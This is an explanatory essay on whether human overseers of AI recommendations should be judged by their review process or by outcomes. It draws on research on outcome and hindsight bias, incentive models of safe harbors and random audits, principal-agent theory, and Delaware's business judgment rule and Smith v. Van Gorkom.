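# Process-based and outcome-based standards for human oversight of AI recommendations

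## What does it mean to judge an overseer by process or by results?

In many workplaces, an AI system now recommends a decision and a person or group, such as a caseworker, doctor, loan officer or board of directors, formally makes it. Part of their job is to catch the system's mistakes. When a mistake gets through, someone has to decide whether they did their job properly. The reviewer can look at how they reached the decision or at how it turned out. Courts and employers faced this choice with directors, doctors and auditors long before AI, and much of the evidence comes from those older settings.

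Suppose an AI system recommends that a benefits officer stop a man's disability payments on the grounds that his income is over the limit. She approves the recommendation. Four months later, an appeal shows that the system had counted a single insurance payout as a monthly wage. The man had qualified for the payments all along, and he has fallen behind on his rent.

Judged by results, the officer failed, because she approved a wrong decision that hurt someone. The time she spent on the file makes no difference. Judging her by process requires facts that the appeal did not bring out. If she opened the bank statements, saw that the bank itself had labelled the payout as salary, and reasonably accepted the figure, she did nothing wrong. If she clicked "approve" without opening the file, she was at fault, and would have been just as much at fault had the man's income really been over the limit.

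The officer is an *overseer*, the person or board that must accept, change or reject an AI recommendation and answers for the decision. The *AI advisor* is the system that recommends a decision which a human formally makes. Under a *process standard*, the overseer is judged by how she reached the decision, and under an *outcome standard*, by its results. (These terms differ from "process supervision" and "outcome supervision", which AI researchers use for two ways of training models.) A *safe harbor* is a rule that shields from liability anyone who took specified steps, whatever the result. An agency's promise never to discipline an officer who had filled in its review form would be a safe harbor.

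An officer can tick "I have reviewed the evidence" on such a form after spending an hour with the bank statements or without reading them at all, and the completed form looks the same either way. *Scrutiny* means checking that could change the decision, rather than recording that a check took place. A *hollow record* is a set of documents describing deliberation that did not happen or could not have changed the decision.

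Careful and careless checking can each end well or badly, which gives four cases.

| The officer's checking | The recommendation she approved | Under a process standard | Under an outcome standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Right | No fault | No fault |
| Careful | Wrong | No fault | Fault |
| Careless | Right | Fault | No fault |
| Careless | Wrong | Fault | Fault |

The two standards disagree only when a careful decision turns out badly or a careless one turns out well. Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, calls a good decision with a bad outcome a "bad beat" and a bad decision with a good outcome "dumb luck", which it labels dangerous. Careless overseers of AI advice usually benefit from dumb luck. If the advisor is right 95 times in 100, an officer who approves everything unread will also be right 95 times in 100, and under a pure outcome standard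 nobody has grounds to complain about her until one of the five errors is discovered.

### From strict liability to safe harbors

Legal rules mostly fall somewhere between the two pure standards. Strict liability lies at the outcome end because whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Negligence comes next. It tests conduct, though many people take it for an outcome rule because they hear of it only after something has gone wrong. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 501. Standard of Care for Health Care Professionals* (2025), a model instruction for jurors, defines a negligent practitioner as one who fails to use the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful practitioners would use. New Mexico's instructions, available on the legal database NMOneSource, add that a doctor does not guarantee a good medical result.

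Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) explain in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, a paper on hindsight in the courtroom, that a plaintiff claiming negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. To decide whether there was a breach, American lawyers often use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than P × L, where P is the probability of the injury without the precaution and L is the size of the loss. All three terms refer to what the defendant should have known beforehand.

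So negligence is already a process test, but it applies only when a bad result has caused damage. It covers only the bottom row of the table above, and a careless officer whose approval happened to be right is not liable.

Gross negligence differs from ordinary negligence mainly in being more lenient, because a court still asks about care but condemns only an extreme departure from it. Under a safe harbor, the judge asks whether the overseer took the steps on a list, rather than whether she took reasonable care, which is open to argument. Mitchell (2023) uses "proceduralism" for a version of this idea in corporate law, in which courts encourage directors to follow certain procedures, such as approval by directors with no stake in the deal, by assuring them that judges will then not interfere with their actions. A list gives the overseer a good deal of certainty, but she also learns from it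 exactly what to put in a record to meet the requirements without doing a real review.

### Luck, outcome bias and hindsight

The simplest argument for judging process is fairness. An overseer controls how she checks a file, but not whether a bank has mislabelled a payment. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that defenders of process standards think it inefficient and unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control, since this rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky.

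People can judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes five studies. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The students read this case twice, well apart in the sequence, once with the operation succeeding and once with the man dying. The physician had the same information both times, and the students could see all of it. They rated the decision at 0.85 on average after the success and at −0.05 after the death.

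This is *outcome bias*, which means letting the result change one's judgment of a decision when it adds no information about how the person decided. Twenty students is a small sample, but the finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. Even among the 44 participants who said the outcome should not be taken into account at all, ratings were about three quarters of a point lower after failure.

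*Hindsight bias*, a different error with a similar effect, leads people who know what happened to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Baron and Hershey had ruled this out by stating the odds in the case, but nobody does that in real disputes, so a judge may make both errors.

Kamin and Rachlinski used the Hand formula in an experiment on how hindsight affects negligence verdicts. Their 76 Stanford students heard evidence about a city drawbridge. An operator to watch the bridge in winter would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent. One group acted as a planning committee before any flood, and 24 percent voted to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood and were told to judge by what the city knew at the time, and 57 percent of them found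 that the city should have hired the operator. In half of the trials, the judge also warned jurors about hindsight and told them to imagine other possible outcomes, which made almost no difference (56 percent against 58).

These were students deciding alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, but specialists show the pattern too. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, asked insolvency lawyers, trustees and others to judge a chief executive's rescue plan. Most of the participants investigate or decide on directors' liability in their work. In the first of two studies, those who read that the company then went bankrupt rated the plan 6.19 on an 11-point scale where higher meant worse, while those who weren't told the outcome rated it 4.83. Their estimates of how likely bankruptcy had been differed much less, at 52 and 48 percent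 respectively. Among these specialists, then, the harsher ratings came mostly from outcome bias and not from a distorted sense of the odds.

The evidence on whether judges resist hindsight bias is mixed. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 article in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found the bias in judges' assessments of negligence. Strohmaier and colleagues, however, cite work in which judges managed to ignore what a police search had found when they ruled on whether there had been grounds for it. Legal training seems to help in some tasks, but not reliably. Negligence is formally a process test, but in practice people apply it more like an outcome test once they know about the harm. Across ten experiments with 2,043 participants, Kneer and Skoczeń found in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* that a harmful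 outcome made the harm seem more probable in retrospect, which led participants to attribute more negligence.

People who expect to be judged by results adjust their decisions accordingly. *The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law* (Eisenberg, 2004) gives the example of a board choosing between two investments of $1 million. The first has a 75 percent chance of gaining $2 million and a 25 percent chance of losing the stake, for an expected value of 0.75 × $2 million − 0.25 × $1 million = $1.25 million. The second has a 90 percent chance of gaining $1 million and otherwise returns the stake, for an expected value of $900,000. Shareholders should want the first. Directors who fear liability for a decision that turns out badly will lean toward the second, because it cannot lose money.

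Auditors may respond to judges' hindsight bias by checking more than they should. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, by Bigus and Georgiou, presents a mathematical model in which auditors foresee this bias and put in more effort than is worthwhile. Lowering the standard to gross negligence generally does not solve the problem.

Which mistakes the benefits officer tries hardest to avoid depends on which ones come to light. A man who wrongly loses his payments will appeal, but one who wrongly keeps them will probably say nothing. If she answers for every error that surfaces, her safest course is to reject any recommendation to stop payments, including the correct ones.

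### Why anyone would judge results

However, people can fake compliance with a process standard, which Patil and colleagues call "cosmetic compliance." In their examples, personnel officers pretend to follow equal-opportunity rules and intelligence analysts pretend to weigh evidence rigorously, while the errors continue. They note that managers often assume results are harder to fake and favor outcome standards for people they distrust. This assumption is only partly right, since people also game badly chosen measures of results. But when a claimant's payment is wrongly stopped, the officer cannot change that result by filling in a form.

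Baron and Hershey themselves accept that results can be fair evidence. A reviewer who does not know what the decision maker knew can learn something from the outcome, especially when the decision maker has reason to deceive. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an outcome counts as evidence to the extent that it is more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, thinks that hindsight bias does affect legal decisions, but complains that critics of the bias have not properly separated it from this rational use of outcomes.

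An example with invented numbers shows what the test implies for AI advice. The advisor is wrong in 5 cases out of 100. A careless officer approves everything, while a careful one rejects 4 of the 5 errors and approves everything else. The careless officer is then five times as likely to approve a wrong recommendation. A reviewer who initially believed that one officer in five was careless should, after seeing one wrong approval, raise the probability that this officer is careless from 20 to about 56 percent. That is enough to justify opening an inquiry but not to settle it. Because both officers approve all 95 correct recommendations, correct approvals cannot show whether an officer checks the advice, although a rejected error can.

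A second argument for judging by results is that whoever writes a list of required steps has to know in advance which steps work. If nobody yet knows which checks catch an AI advisor's errors, a fixed list binds the officer to someone else's guesses and gives her little reason to look for anything better. Patil and colleagues present defenders of outcome standards as wanting to press employees to find new ways to control supposedly uncontrollable results. An experienced officer may know that insurance payouts cause trouble long before the manual mentions them.

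Most working systems combine process and outcome standards. Patil and colleagues give the example of investment guidelines that cap the risks a manager may take and reward returns within the cap. They warn that such hybrids often go wrong because people facing two goals tend to concentrate on one. Experiments can test whether people decide better when they expect a review of their reasoning or of their results, and the answer depends on the task.

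### What one should do and what a court will penalize

Lawyers distinguish what Eisenberg calls a *standard of conduct*, which states how someone should carry out a role, from a *standard of review*, which is the test a court applies when it decides whether to impose liability or grant some other remedy. The two coincide for a car driver, who should drive carefully and is judged in a lawsuit by whether he did.

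For company directors, the standard of conduct usually differs from the standard courts use to review their decisions. A director should make reasonable decisions by a reasonable process, but under the business judgment rule courts largely decline to review the merits of a decision that disinterested directors made in good faith after informing themselves. In the 2013 *Trados* opinion, the Delaware Courts said that the standard of review is more forgiving of directors than the standard of conduct in every situation. Eisenberg defends this gap, arguing that heavy liability would deter able directors, could fall on people unfairly and would push boards toward timid choices like the second investment above.

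The idea goes back to Eisenberg (1993), in *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review*, and not everyone accepts it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (2020) calls the divergence "ostensible" and questions whether it sets corporate law apart. The distinction is useful for AI oversight even if the critics are right about Delaware, because an agency can easily create such a gap itself. Its manual may tell officers to check every recommendation against the source documents, while its disciplinary rules apply only to officers who fail to complete the review form. Following the manual is then the standard of conduct, and completing the form is the standard of review. An officer who cares about claimants will follow the manual, but one who cares mainly about her own position will spend only as long on a file as the form takes, even if that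 is ten seconds.

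## When does a safe harbor for documented review give a reason to look hard?

How long an officer spends on a file depends partly on what she stands to lose by skimming it. An illustrative model with invented numbers quantifies that loss and helps separate the factors that determine whether promising protection for documented review leads officers to do any reviewing.

The standard reasoning in the economics of law enforcement is that people break a rule if they gain more by breaking it than they expect to lose in sanctions. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and Gary Becker in 1968. An officer who approves a file unread gains the time and effort she would have spent reading it.

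### The model

The AI advisor gives a wrong recommendation with probability p. Scrutinizing a file costs the officer c, counting her time and effort in money. Scrutiny catches a wrong recommendation with probability q, her detection rate. An error she misses harms someone and comes to light, and she then faces a sanction S. She never rejects a correct recommendation, and she wants to minimize her average cost. She fills in the review form whether or not she has scrutinized the file, so the cost of the form doesn't affect her choice.

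Take the outcome standard first. If she approves everything unread, errors get through with probability p and she expects to lose pS per file. If she scrutinizes, an error gets through only when the advisor is wrong and she misses it, which has probability p(1 − q). Her expected cost is then c + p(1 − q)S. Scrutiny is cheaper when c + p(1 − q)S < pS, which simplifies to:

c < pqS

Under the safe harbor, a genuine record always protects her, even if she missed the error, so scrutiny costs her c and nothing more. If she skips it and leaves a hollow record, she pays only when the advisor was wrong and the court recognizes the record as hollow. Call the probability of recognition t. She expects to lose ptS, so scrutiny pays if:

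c < ptS

The condition no longer depends on the overseer's detection rate, because the safe harbor rewards her for having looked, however good she is at finding errors. Comparing the two right-hand sides shows that the safe harbor gives the stronger incentive only when t is greater than q, meaning that courts spot hollow records more reliably than overseers spot errors. The safe harbor therefore compares best where overseers catch very few errors, which is also where their review does the least good.

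Suppose the sanction is $10,000, scrutiny costs $50, the advisor is wrong 5 percent of the time, the officer catches 40 percent of errors and courts recognize 5 percent of hollow records. Under the outcome standard, scrutiny saves her 5% × 40% × $10,000 = $200 in expected sanctions, so she reads the file. Under the safe harbor, it saves her 5% × 5% × $10,000 = $25, so she fills in the form without reading the file. Courts would have to recognize more than 10 percent of hollow records to give her a reason to read it.

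If the advisor improves until it is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, her expected sanction for not reading a file falls to $20 under the outcome standard and $2.50 under the safe harbor, so neither gives her a reason to spend $50 reading it. Even if courts recognized every hollow record, an unread file would cost her 0.5% × $10,000 = $50 on average, the same as reading it. A larger sanction could give her a reason to read, but it would have to exceed $25,000 under the outcome standard and $200,000 under the safe harbor.

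### Checking before anything goes wrong

An agency can avoid this dependence on p by not waiting for harm. Suppose that an auditor picks a share r of all files at random, whether or not anything went wrong, and recognizes a hollow record with probability t. Leaving aside any later court case, an officer with a hollow record expects to lose rtS, and scrutiny pays if:

c < rtS

The advisor's error rate no longer matters. An auditor may also be more likely than a court to recognize a hollow record, because she can question the officer about a file from last week. If she audits 2 percent of files and recognizes half of the hollow records, scrutiny is worth 2% × 50% × $10,000 = $100 to the officer.

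This works only if the auditor examines how the officer reviewed the file. An auditor who checks only whether the approval was correct will almost never find anything wrong. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, such audits alone would give the officer an incentive of 2% × 0.5% × 40% × $10,000, or 40 cents.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this point in a similar model, where workers choose how much effort to put into checking an AI's output and receive payments instead of sanctions. If pay depends only on whether the finished work is correct, the pay needed to sustain any level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero, even with random spot checks of accuracy. When pay is a linear function of the number of correct answers and workers are indifferent to risk, expected pay must be at least some constant divided by p. A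 sanction is cheaper for the agency than a bonus, because nobody pays when the work is right, but its size must grow in the same way. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors at a fixed rate and rewarding workers for catching them, which makes effort independent of p.

However, more scrutiny can cost more than the harm it prevents. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, the audits lead the officer to spend $50 reading each file. If a missed error does $10,000 of harm, her reading prevents an average of 0.5% × 40% × $10,000 = $20 of harm per file. That is $30 less than the reading costs, even before the agency pays the auditor.

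| | Formula | p = 5% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's gain from scrutiny, outcome standard | pqS | $200 | $20 |
| Officer's gain from scrutiny, safe harbor | ptS | $25 | $2.50 |
| Officer's gain from scrutiny, random audits | rtS | $100 | $100 |
| Harm that scrutiny prevents, at $10,000 per missed error | pq × harm | $200 | $20 |

The first and last rows match because the sanction equals the harm. An officer under that outcome standard reads a file exactly when reading it is worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell derive the same result for fines in general. If enforcement is certain, a fine equal to the harm leads people to do a harmful act only when they gain more from it than others lose. So a standard is not necessarily failing when officers have less incentive to read files as the advisor improves.

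A safe harbor for documented review gives a reason to look hard when the harm is larger than the sanction. With an error rate of 0.5 percent, a $50 review is worth having once a missed error does more than $25,000 of damage. If a missed error does $100,000 of damage, each review prevents $200 of harm, but an officer who can lose at most $10,000 gains only $20 from doing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same gap among companies that deploy AI. Each company pays the whole cost of verifying the system's work but gets only a small part of the benefit. Where liability is weak, or harm is diffuse and slow to appear, companies put no effort into verification.

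### When a genuine record fails

So far a genuine record has always protected the officer. Suppose instead that courts wrongly reject genuine records with probability f. A careful officer runs this risk only when an error has slipped past her, so scrutiny now costs her c + p(1 − q)fS, and it pays if:

c < pS[t − (1 − q)f]

Every increase in f weakens the incentive. With the original numbers and f at 5 percent, courts reject genuine and hollow records equally often, and the gain from scrutiny falls from $25 to $10. The outcome standard is the special case in which courts reject all records of both kinds, so t and f are both 1 and the condition becomes c < pqS again.

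In the model, the officer either reads or doesn't read. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), a survey of research on mistaken verdicts, reports that when people face a yes-or-no choice like this, convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty both reduce compliance. But when people choose how much care to take, uncertainty about what a court will require can lead them to take more care than necessary. An officer who doesn't know whether a court will expect ten minutes of reading or thirty may read for forty to be safe.

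Whether she does depends on which errors she must answer for. In Schwartz's example, a fence to stop cricket balls should be ten feet high, but courts mistakenly demand eleven. If the owner of a ten-foot fence is liable for every injury, he has a strong reason to build higher. If he is liable only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, the extra foot costs him more than it saves. For the benefits officer, an error that no reading of the file could have revealed is like a ball that would clear even the eleven-foot fence. If she must answer for those errors too, she will tend to over-check. Schwartz also found almost no evidence on how often courts make mistakes of either kind, so nobody can look up realistic values of t and f.

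### What a clean record is worth as evidence

Courts and agencies can use records without letting them settle the case. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) models a principal, such as an employer, who sees a result but not the effort of an agent who dislikes risk. A contract based on the result alone gives the agent a reason to work, but it also makes him bear some bad luck. Holmstrom proved that an additional signal allows a contract that leaves both strictly better off if and only if the signal is informative, meaning that it reveals something about effort that the result does not. An informative signal has this benefit even if it is very noisy, provided that it costs nothing to obtain and use. It remains informative if the principal collects it only after a bad result, as a court does, or at random, as an auditor does.

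*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard the informativeness principle as the most robust result in the field. The principle gives a reason to look at review records, because they are informative whenever courts recognize hollow records more often than they reject genuine ones. But it does not justify a safe harbor. In Holmstrom's best contract, bonuses increase with the strength of the evidence for high effort, and penalties increase with the strength of the evidence for low effort. Under a safe harbor, a clean record cancels the whole sanction even when it is weak evidence of effort.

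With the original numbers, safe harbor protection after harm is evidence that the officer was careless. Suppose careful officers handle 10,000 files and careless officers handle another 10,000, and each group receives 500 wrong recommendations. The careful officers miss 300 of them, and their records protect them every time. The careless officers miss all 500, and courts recognize 25 of their records as hollow, so the other 475 pass. Among officers whom the safe harbor protects after harm, the careless therefore outnumber the careful by 475 to 300. The careful outnumber the careless only when t is greater than q, which is why the safe harbor gives the stronger incentive under the same condition.

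### Effort goes where the reviewer looks

Time spent on the form may also reduce the time spent on the bank statements. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied agents whose principal can measure performance on only some of their tasks. Their example is a home contractor who divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and attention to detail, which she cannot. They assume that the job is worthless if the contractor neglects the unmeasured part, that he finds effort equally burdensome whichever part he spends it on, and that he will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Among pay schemes that are linear in measured performance, the efficient one is then a fixed wage, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all of his attention to the deadline.

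The officer's form is like the deadline, and her reading of the file is like the attention to detail. The parallel is loose, because a safe harbor offers protection rather than a bonus. Still, if a well-completed form has no value when the officer hasn't read the file, an agency that rewards good forms may get less scrutiny from its officers than one that ignores the forms and relies on the checking they would do anyway.

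Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger if one task makes the other easier. A form that requires the officer to copy the date and description of each deposit from the bank statement makes it easier to check the income figure, because the copying is most of the work. A form that requires three sentences on "factors considered" may do the opposite, since she can write them without opening the statement.

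A record also reveals what the officer decided, and that can affect the decision itself. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models experts who have no performance-based contract and care only about being thought able. Each receives a private signal about which of two actions is right. The principal always sees the consequence and may also see the action. In the model, seeing the action hurts the principal only when one signal would be much better news about the expert's ability than the other. Experts then ignore their own signals and do what an able expert would be expected to do, so the principal gets worse decisions and learns nothing about who is able. If the signals differ less, seeing the action leaves decisions unchanged and the principal learns more about ability.

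In Prat's example, half of the experts are good and two states of the world, 0 and 1, are equally likely. Good experts always recognize state 1 but can only guess in state 0, while bad experts guess in both. A signal of 1 is therefore evidence of ability. If the principal sees actions, an expert whose signal is 0 does better by pretending it was 1, so the experts stop following their signals, all choose the same action, and are right half of the time. If the principal sees only consequences, the experts follow their signals and are right five times in eight.

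This could happen to the benefits officer if her managers believe that able officers usually agree with the AI. She may notice an odd deposit but approve the recommendation anyway because disagreement would look bad on the file. Prat finds that only the fear of failure deters such conformity. A principal can more safely observe actions when she is also more likely to observe their consequences. Managers who look no further than a clean record remove the officer's fear of failure but still see whether she agreed with the AI.

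*Costly transparency* (2012) goes further and shows that if the principal already has strong grounds to expect one state of the world, it is never best for her to observe both the expert's action and its consequences. An AI advisor that is right 99.5 percent of the time supplies such grounds. But both results concern experts who want to look competent, and an officer who mainly worries about a lawsuit may behave differently.

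### What the model leaves out

Many people check their work without any threat of a sanction. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it. An officer with that kind of professional pride will willingly do the first few minutes of reading under any standard. It is less clear how long her pride will last when there is almost never anything to find. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarizes theoretical work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, concludes that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The job may also attract less conscientious people. In *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a model of peer review with AI assistance, a sufficiently capable AI leads such reviewers, who would once have declined, to accept the work and shirk it.

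Reputation can supply some of the incentive that a safe harbor removes. Suppose the officer loses standing worth R to her when an error is publicized, whatever her record contains. Scrutiny under the safe harbor is then worthwhile for her if c < ptS + pqR. With the original numbers, an R of just over $1,250 is enough to make her read the file. If the advisor's error rate falls to 0.5 percent, R must exceed $23,750. Concern for reputation may also lead her to conform, as it does in Prat's model.

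S cannot exceed what the officer can pay. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay a judgment "judgment-proof", and Polinsky and Shavell note that fines deter too little when a person's wealth is less than the harm. If the officer has only $4,000 to lose, her gain from scrutiny falls from $200 to $80 under the outcome standard and from $25 to $10 under the safe harbor. If her employer pays on her behalf, she may have no financial reason to read at all, although the employer then has a reason to supervise her.

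Finally, the officer acts on the detection rate she believes she has. If she thinks she would catch only 5 percent of errors, she will value scrutiny at $25 under the outcome standard and skip it, even though it is actually worth $200. The safe harbor avoids this mistake because its condition does not depend on q. Overconfidence is harder to deal with. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, cites 2023 research on how an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately. An officer who believes a glance at the bank statement will expose any error will glance at it, approve the recommendation and record that she reviewed the evidence. She will be sincere, so a court looking for signs of pretense will not find any.

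## How does the business judgment rule protect a decision that turned out badly?

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies. Under the business judgment rule, its courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was best for the company. A shareholder who sues over a decision that turned out badly has to prove otherwise.

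Laster (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which tries company disputes without a jury, explained how the rule works in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*. The shareholder can rebut the presumption by proving that directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or failed to exercise due care, which in practice means they were grossly negligent in informing themselves. She must prove this about enough directors to affect the vote, which means two on a board of three. If she fails, the judge asks only whether the decision was rational, meaning that it was one logical way to pursue the company's goals. A decision that lost a lot of money passes this test if it made sense when the directors made it.

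If the plaintiff overcomes the business judgment rule, the directors can still win by proving that the decision was entirely fair to the company, both in how they handled it and in the price. An honest belief that it was fair is not enough. Judges also have an intermediate test, called enhanced scrutiny, in which they ask whether the directors acted reasonably. They use it in situations such as the sale of a company, where pressure can sway even independent directors.

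The test a court applies often decides the case. In 2011, the Court of Chancery ordered Southern Peru Copper's controlling shareholder to pay $1.347 billion over its sale of another mining company to Southern Peru. Williams, Koch and Lyons (2012) explain in *Director Liability* that a committee of independent directors had approved the purchase after its financial adviser called the deal fair. Because the seller controlled the buyer, the judge applied the entire fairness test. He worked through the adviser's valuation, found that it obscured what Southern Peru was getting, and awarded the difference between the price paid and a fair one. Under the business judgment rule, he would have had little reason to examine the valuation.

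The rule is looser than a safe harbor because directors have no list of steps to complete. Because the shareholder must prove gross negligence, courts condemn fewer careful boards, which lowers f in the previous section's model, but they also expose fewer careless ones, which lowers t.

### Why courts adopted it

Delaware's corporation statute puts the board in charge of the company's business, and judges do not want to take over that job and doubt they would do it well. Chancellor Allen wrote in the 1996 *Caremark* case that a court can never judge directors' care by the content of a decision that led to a loss, apart from asking whether they acted in good faith or used a rational process. Like Eisenberg, he worried about deterring good candidates for the board.

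These reasons support leaving directors alone, but they don't explain why courts should care about procedure in particular. Mitchell argues that this emphasis came late. In his account, by the end of the twentieth century Delaware courts had become fixated on boards' internal processes and paid less attention to directors' discretion and expertise. The change makes records more important, because a judge who defers to directors for following a good procedure, rather than for knowing the business, will want evidence that they followed it.

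### *Smith v. Van Gorkom*

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the case that made boards worry about procedure, began at Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company with more tax credits than it could use. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was nearing retirement at 65, began looking for a buyer. According to Justice Horsey's opinion, the finance department had roughly calculated what a buyer could afford to borrow against Trans Union's cash flow, and found that the purchase would be easy to finance at $50 a share and very difficult at $60. Van Gorkom settled on $55 and proposed it to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. The shares closed at $37.25 on the day before the board met, so shareholders would receive a premium of about 48 percent.

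Pritzker wanted an answer by Sunday evening, September 21. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was about. An hour before the meeting, he told his senior managers about the deal, and nearly all of them opposed it. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, thought the price was too low.

Van Gorkom then spoke to the board for 20 minutes. The merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study, and the directors had no written summary of its terms and no valuation of the company. Romans told them that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices. According to several directors, a lawyer warned that shareholders might sue if the board turned the offer down. The board approved the sale after about two hours. Neither Van Gorkom nor any other director had read the agreement when he signed it that evening at a party he was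 hosting for the opening of the Chicago opera season.

Shareholders sued and lost at trial, but in January 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two. The majority held that the directors had been grossly negligent because they did not know what the company was worth and made no serious attempt to find out. The directors believed that the stock market undervalued Trans Union, so a large premium over the market price was little evidence of the company's value. The majority did not find that $55 was a bad price, and the shareholders had not claimed that it was grossly inadequate.

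Horsey noted that no director asked Romans why he put $55 at the bottom of his range. If one had, Romans would presumably have explained that his figures showed what a buyer could finance, not what the shares were worth. An overseer can make the same mistake with an AI advisor's score if the system was built to measure something other than what the overseer needs to know. The majority did not insist on any particular document, and said expressly that the law required neither an outside valuation nor a banker's opinion.

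The directors also pointed to a meeting on January 26, 1981, after the lawsuit had begun, where they went over the whole history of the deal with three outside lawyers present and recorded a full review in the minutes. The majority gave this meeting no weight because the company already had a binding contract by then. The board could not back out without risking a suit from Pritzker unless it had already signed a better deal with someone else.

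Missing records also hurt the directors. They testified that they had approved the sale on condition that Trans Union could accept a better offer. The minutes contained no such condition, and the directors never produced the agreement as it stood on the day of the meeting, so the majority inferred that it would not have helped them.

It is hard to tell whether the shareholders lost anything. The investment firm KKR offered the equivalent of $60 a share in December 1980, subject to financing, but withdrew within hours. GE Credit was prepared to offer $2 to $5 more than Pritzker's $55 but needed more time, which Pritzker refused to allow. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a judge to determine the fair value of the shares, and the directors would owe damages only if it was more than $55. They were therefore liable because of their process, but the amount they owed depended on the shareholders'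 loss, which could have been zero.

Justice McNeilly dissented, comparing the majority opinion to "an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury." He stressed that the five insiders had served on corporate boards for a combined 68 years, and that the five outsiders had a combined 53 years on Trans Union's own board. Justice Christie also dissented and would have upheld the judgment in the directors' favor. The disagreement was partly about whether people who know a business well can decide quickly without being careless. McNeilly was right that they generally can, but these directors failed to ask where the price came from.

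### Was it really about takeovers?

Macey and Miller, in *Trans Union Reconsidered* (1988), thought that the facts of *Van Gorkom* did not show even ordinary negligence. They wrote that many boards make equally large decisions with less deliberation, and that Trans Union's board had a generous offer that was about to expire. They concluded that the decision was meant to help boards deal with "rush" bids and that *Van Gorkom* was not really a business judgment case.

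If a board refuses such a bid or delays, the bidder may leave and shareholders may sue over the lost premium. If it accepts, they may sue over the lost chance of an auction. After *Van Gorkom*, directors could safely answer that they needed time to get a banker's opinion. They could use the delay to prepare defenses if they wanted the company to stay independent, or, if they wanted to sell, get a quick opinion, hold a well-documented discussion and approve the deal with almost no risk of personal liability.

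This reading explains why a court known for favoring management ruled so harshly against one board, and why, as Macey and Miller found, no surge in liability followed. If they are right, the case is weak evidence that courts punish hasty decisions in general. But Horsey's opinion relies throughout on what the directors failed to learn, and he cited an earlier case about the hurried sale of an oil subsidiary, which did not involve a bid for the whole company.

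*Smith v. Van Gorkom and the Kobayashi Maru*, a later article, also places the case among the takeover rulings of 1985, but it defends the central holding that the directors breached their duties. It argues that the remedy was the disaster. In *Revlon*, later that year, the same court could stop a badly handled sale with an injunction because the deal had not closed. Trans Union's merger had closed years before the court ruled, so only damages were left.

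Those damages were large for individuals. Macey and Miller report that the case settled for $23.5 million, of which the company's insurance covered only $10 million. The acquirer paid most of the rest, leaving the directors about $2.5 million to pay, and Van Gorkom paid the outside directors' portion. The settlement came to less than $2 a share, based on Van Gorkom's figure of $690 million for the whole company at $55 a share.

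### The legislature removes the damages

Insurance for directors became expensive and hard to get, and business people questioned whether a board seat was worth the risk. Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of the corporation statute, which took effect in July 1986. It allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, including gross carelessness. This protection, which lawyers call *exculpation*, does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends or improper personal gains. Williams and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of public companies incorporated in Delaware adopted such a clause.

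In the model, exculpation sets S to zero for a director who was merely careless. The threat of damages then gives her no reason to read the papers, even if courts are good at recognizing hollow records. Shareholders can still enforce the duty of care by asking a judge to block a deal before it closes, and if they prove gross negligence, directors must still show that the decision was entirely fair.

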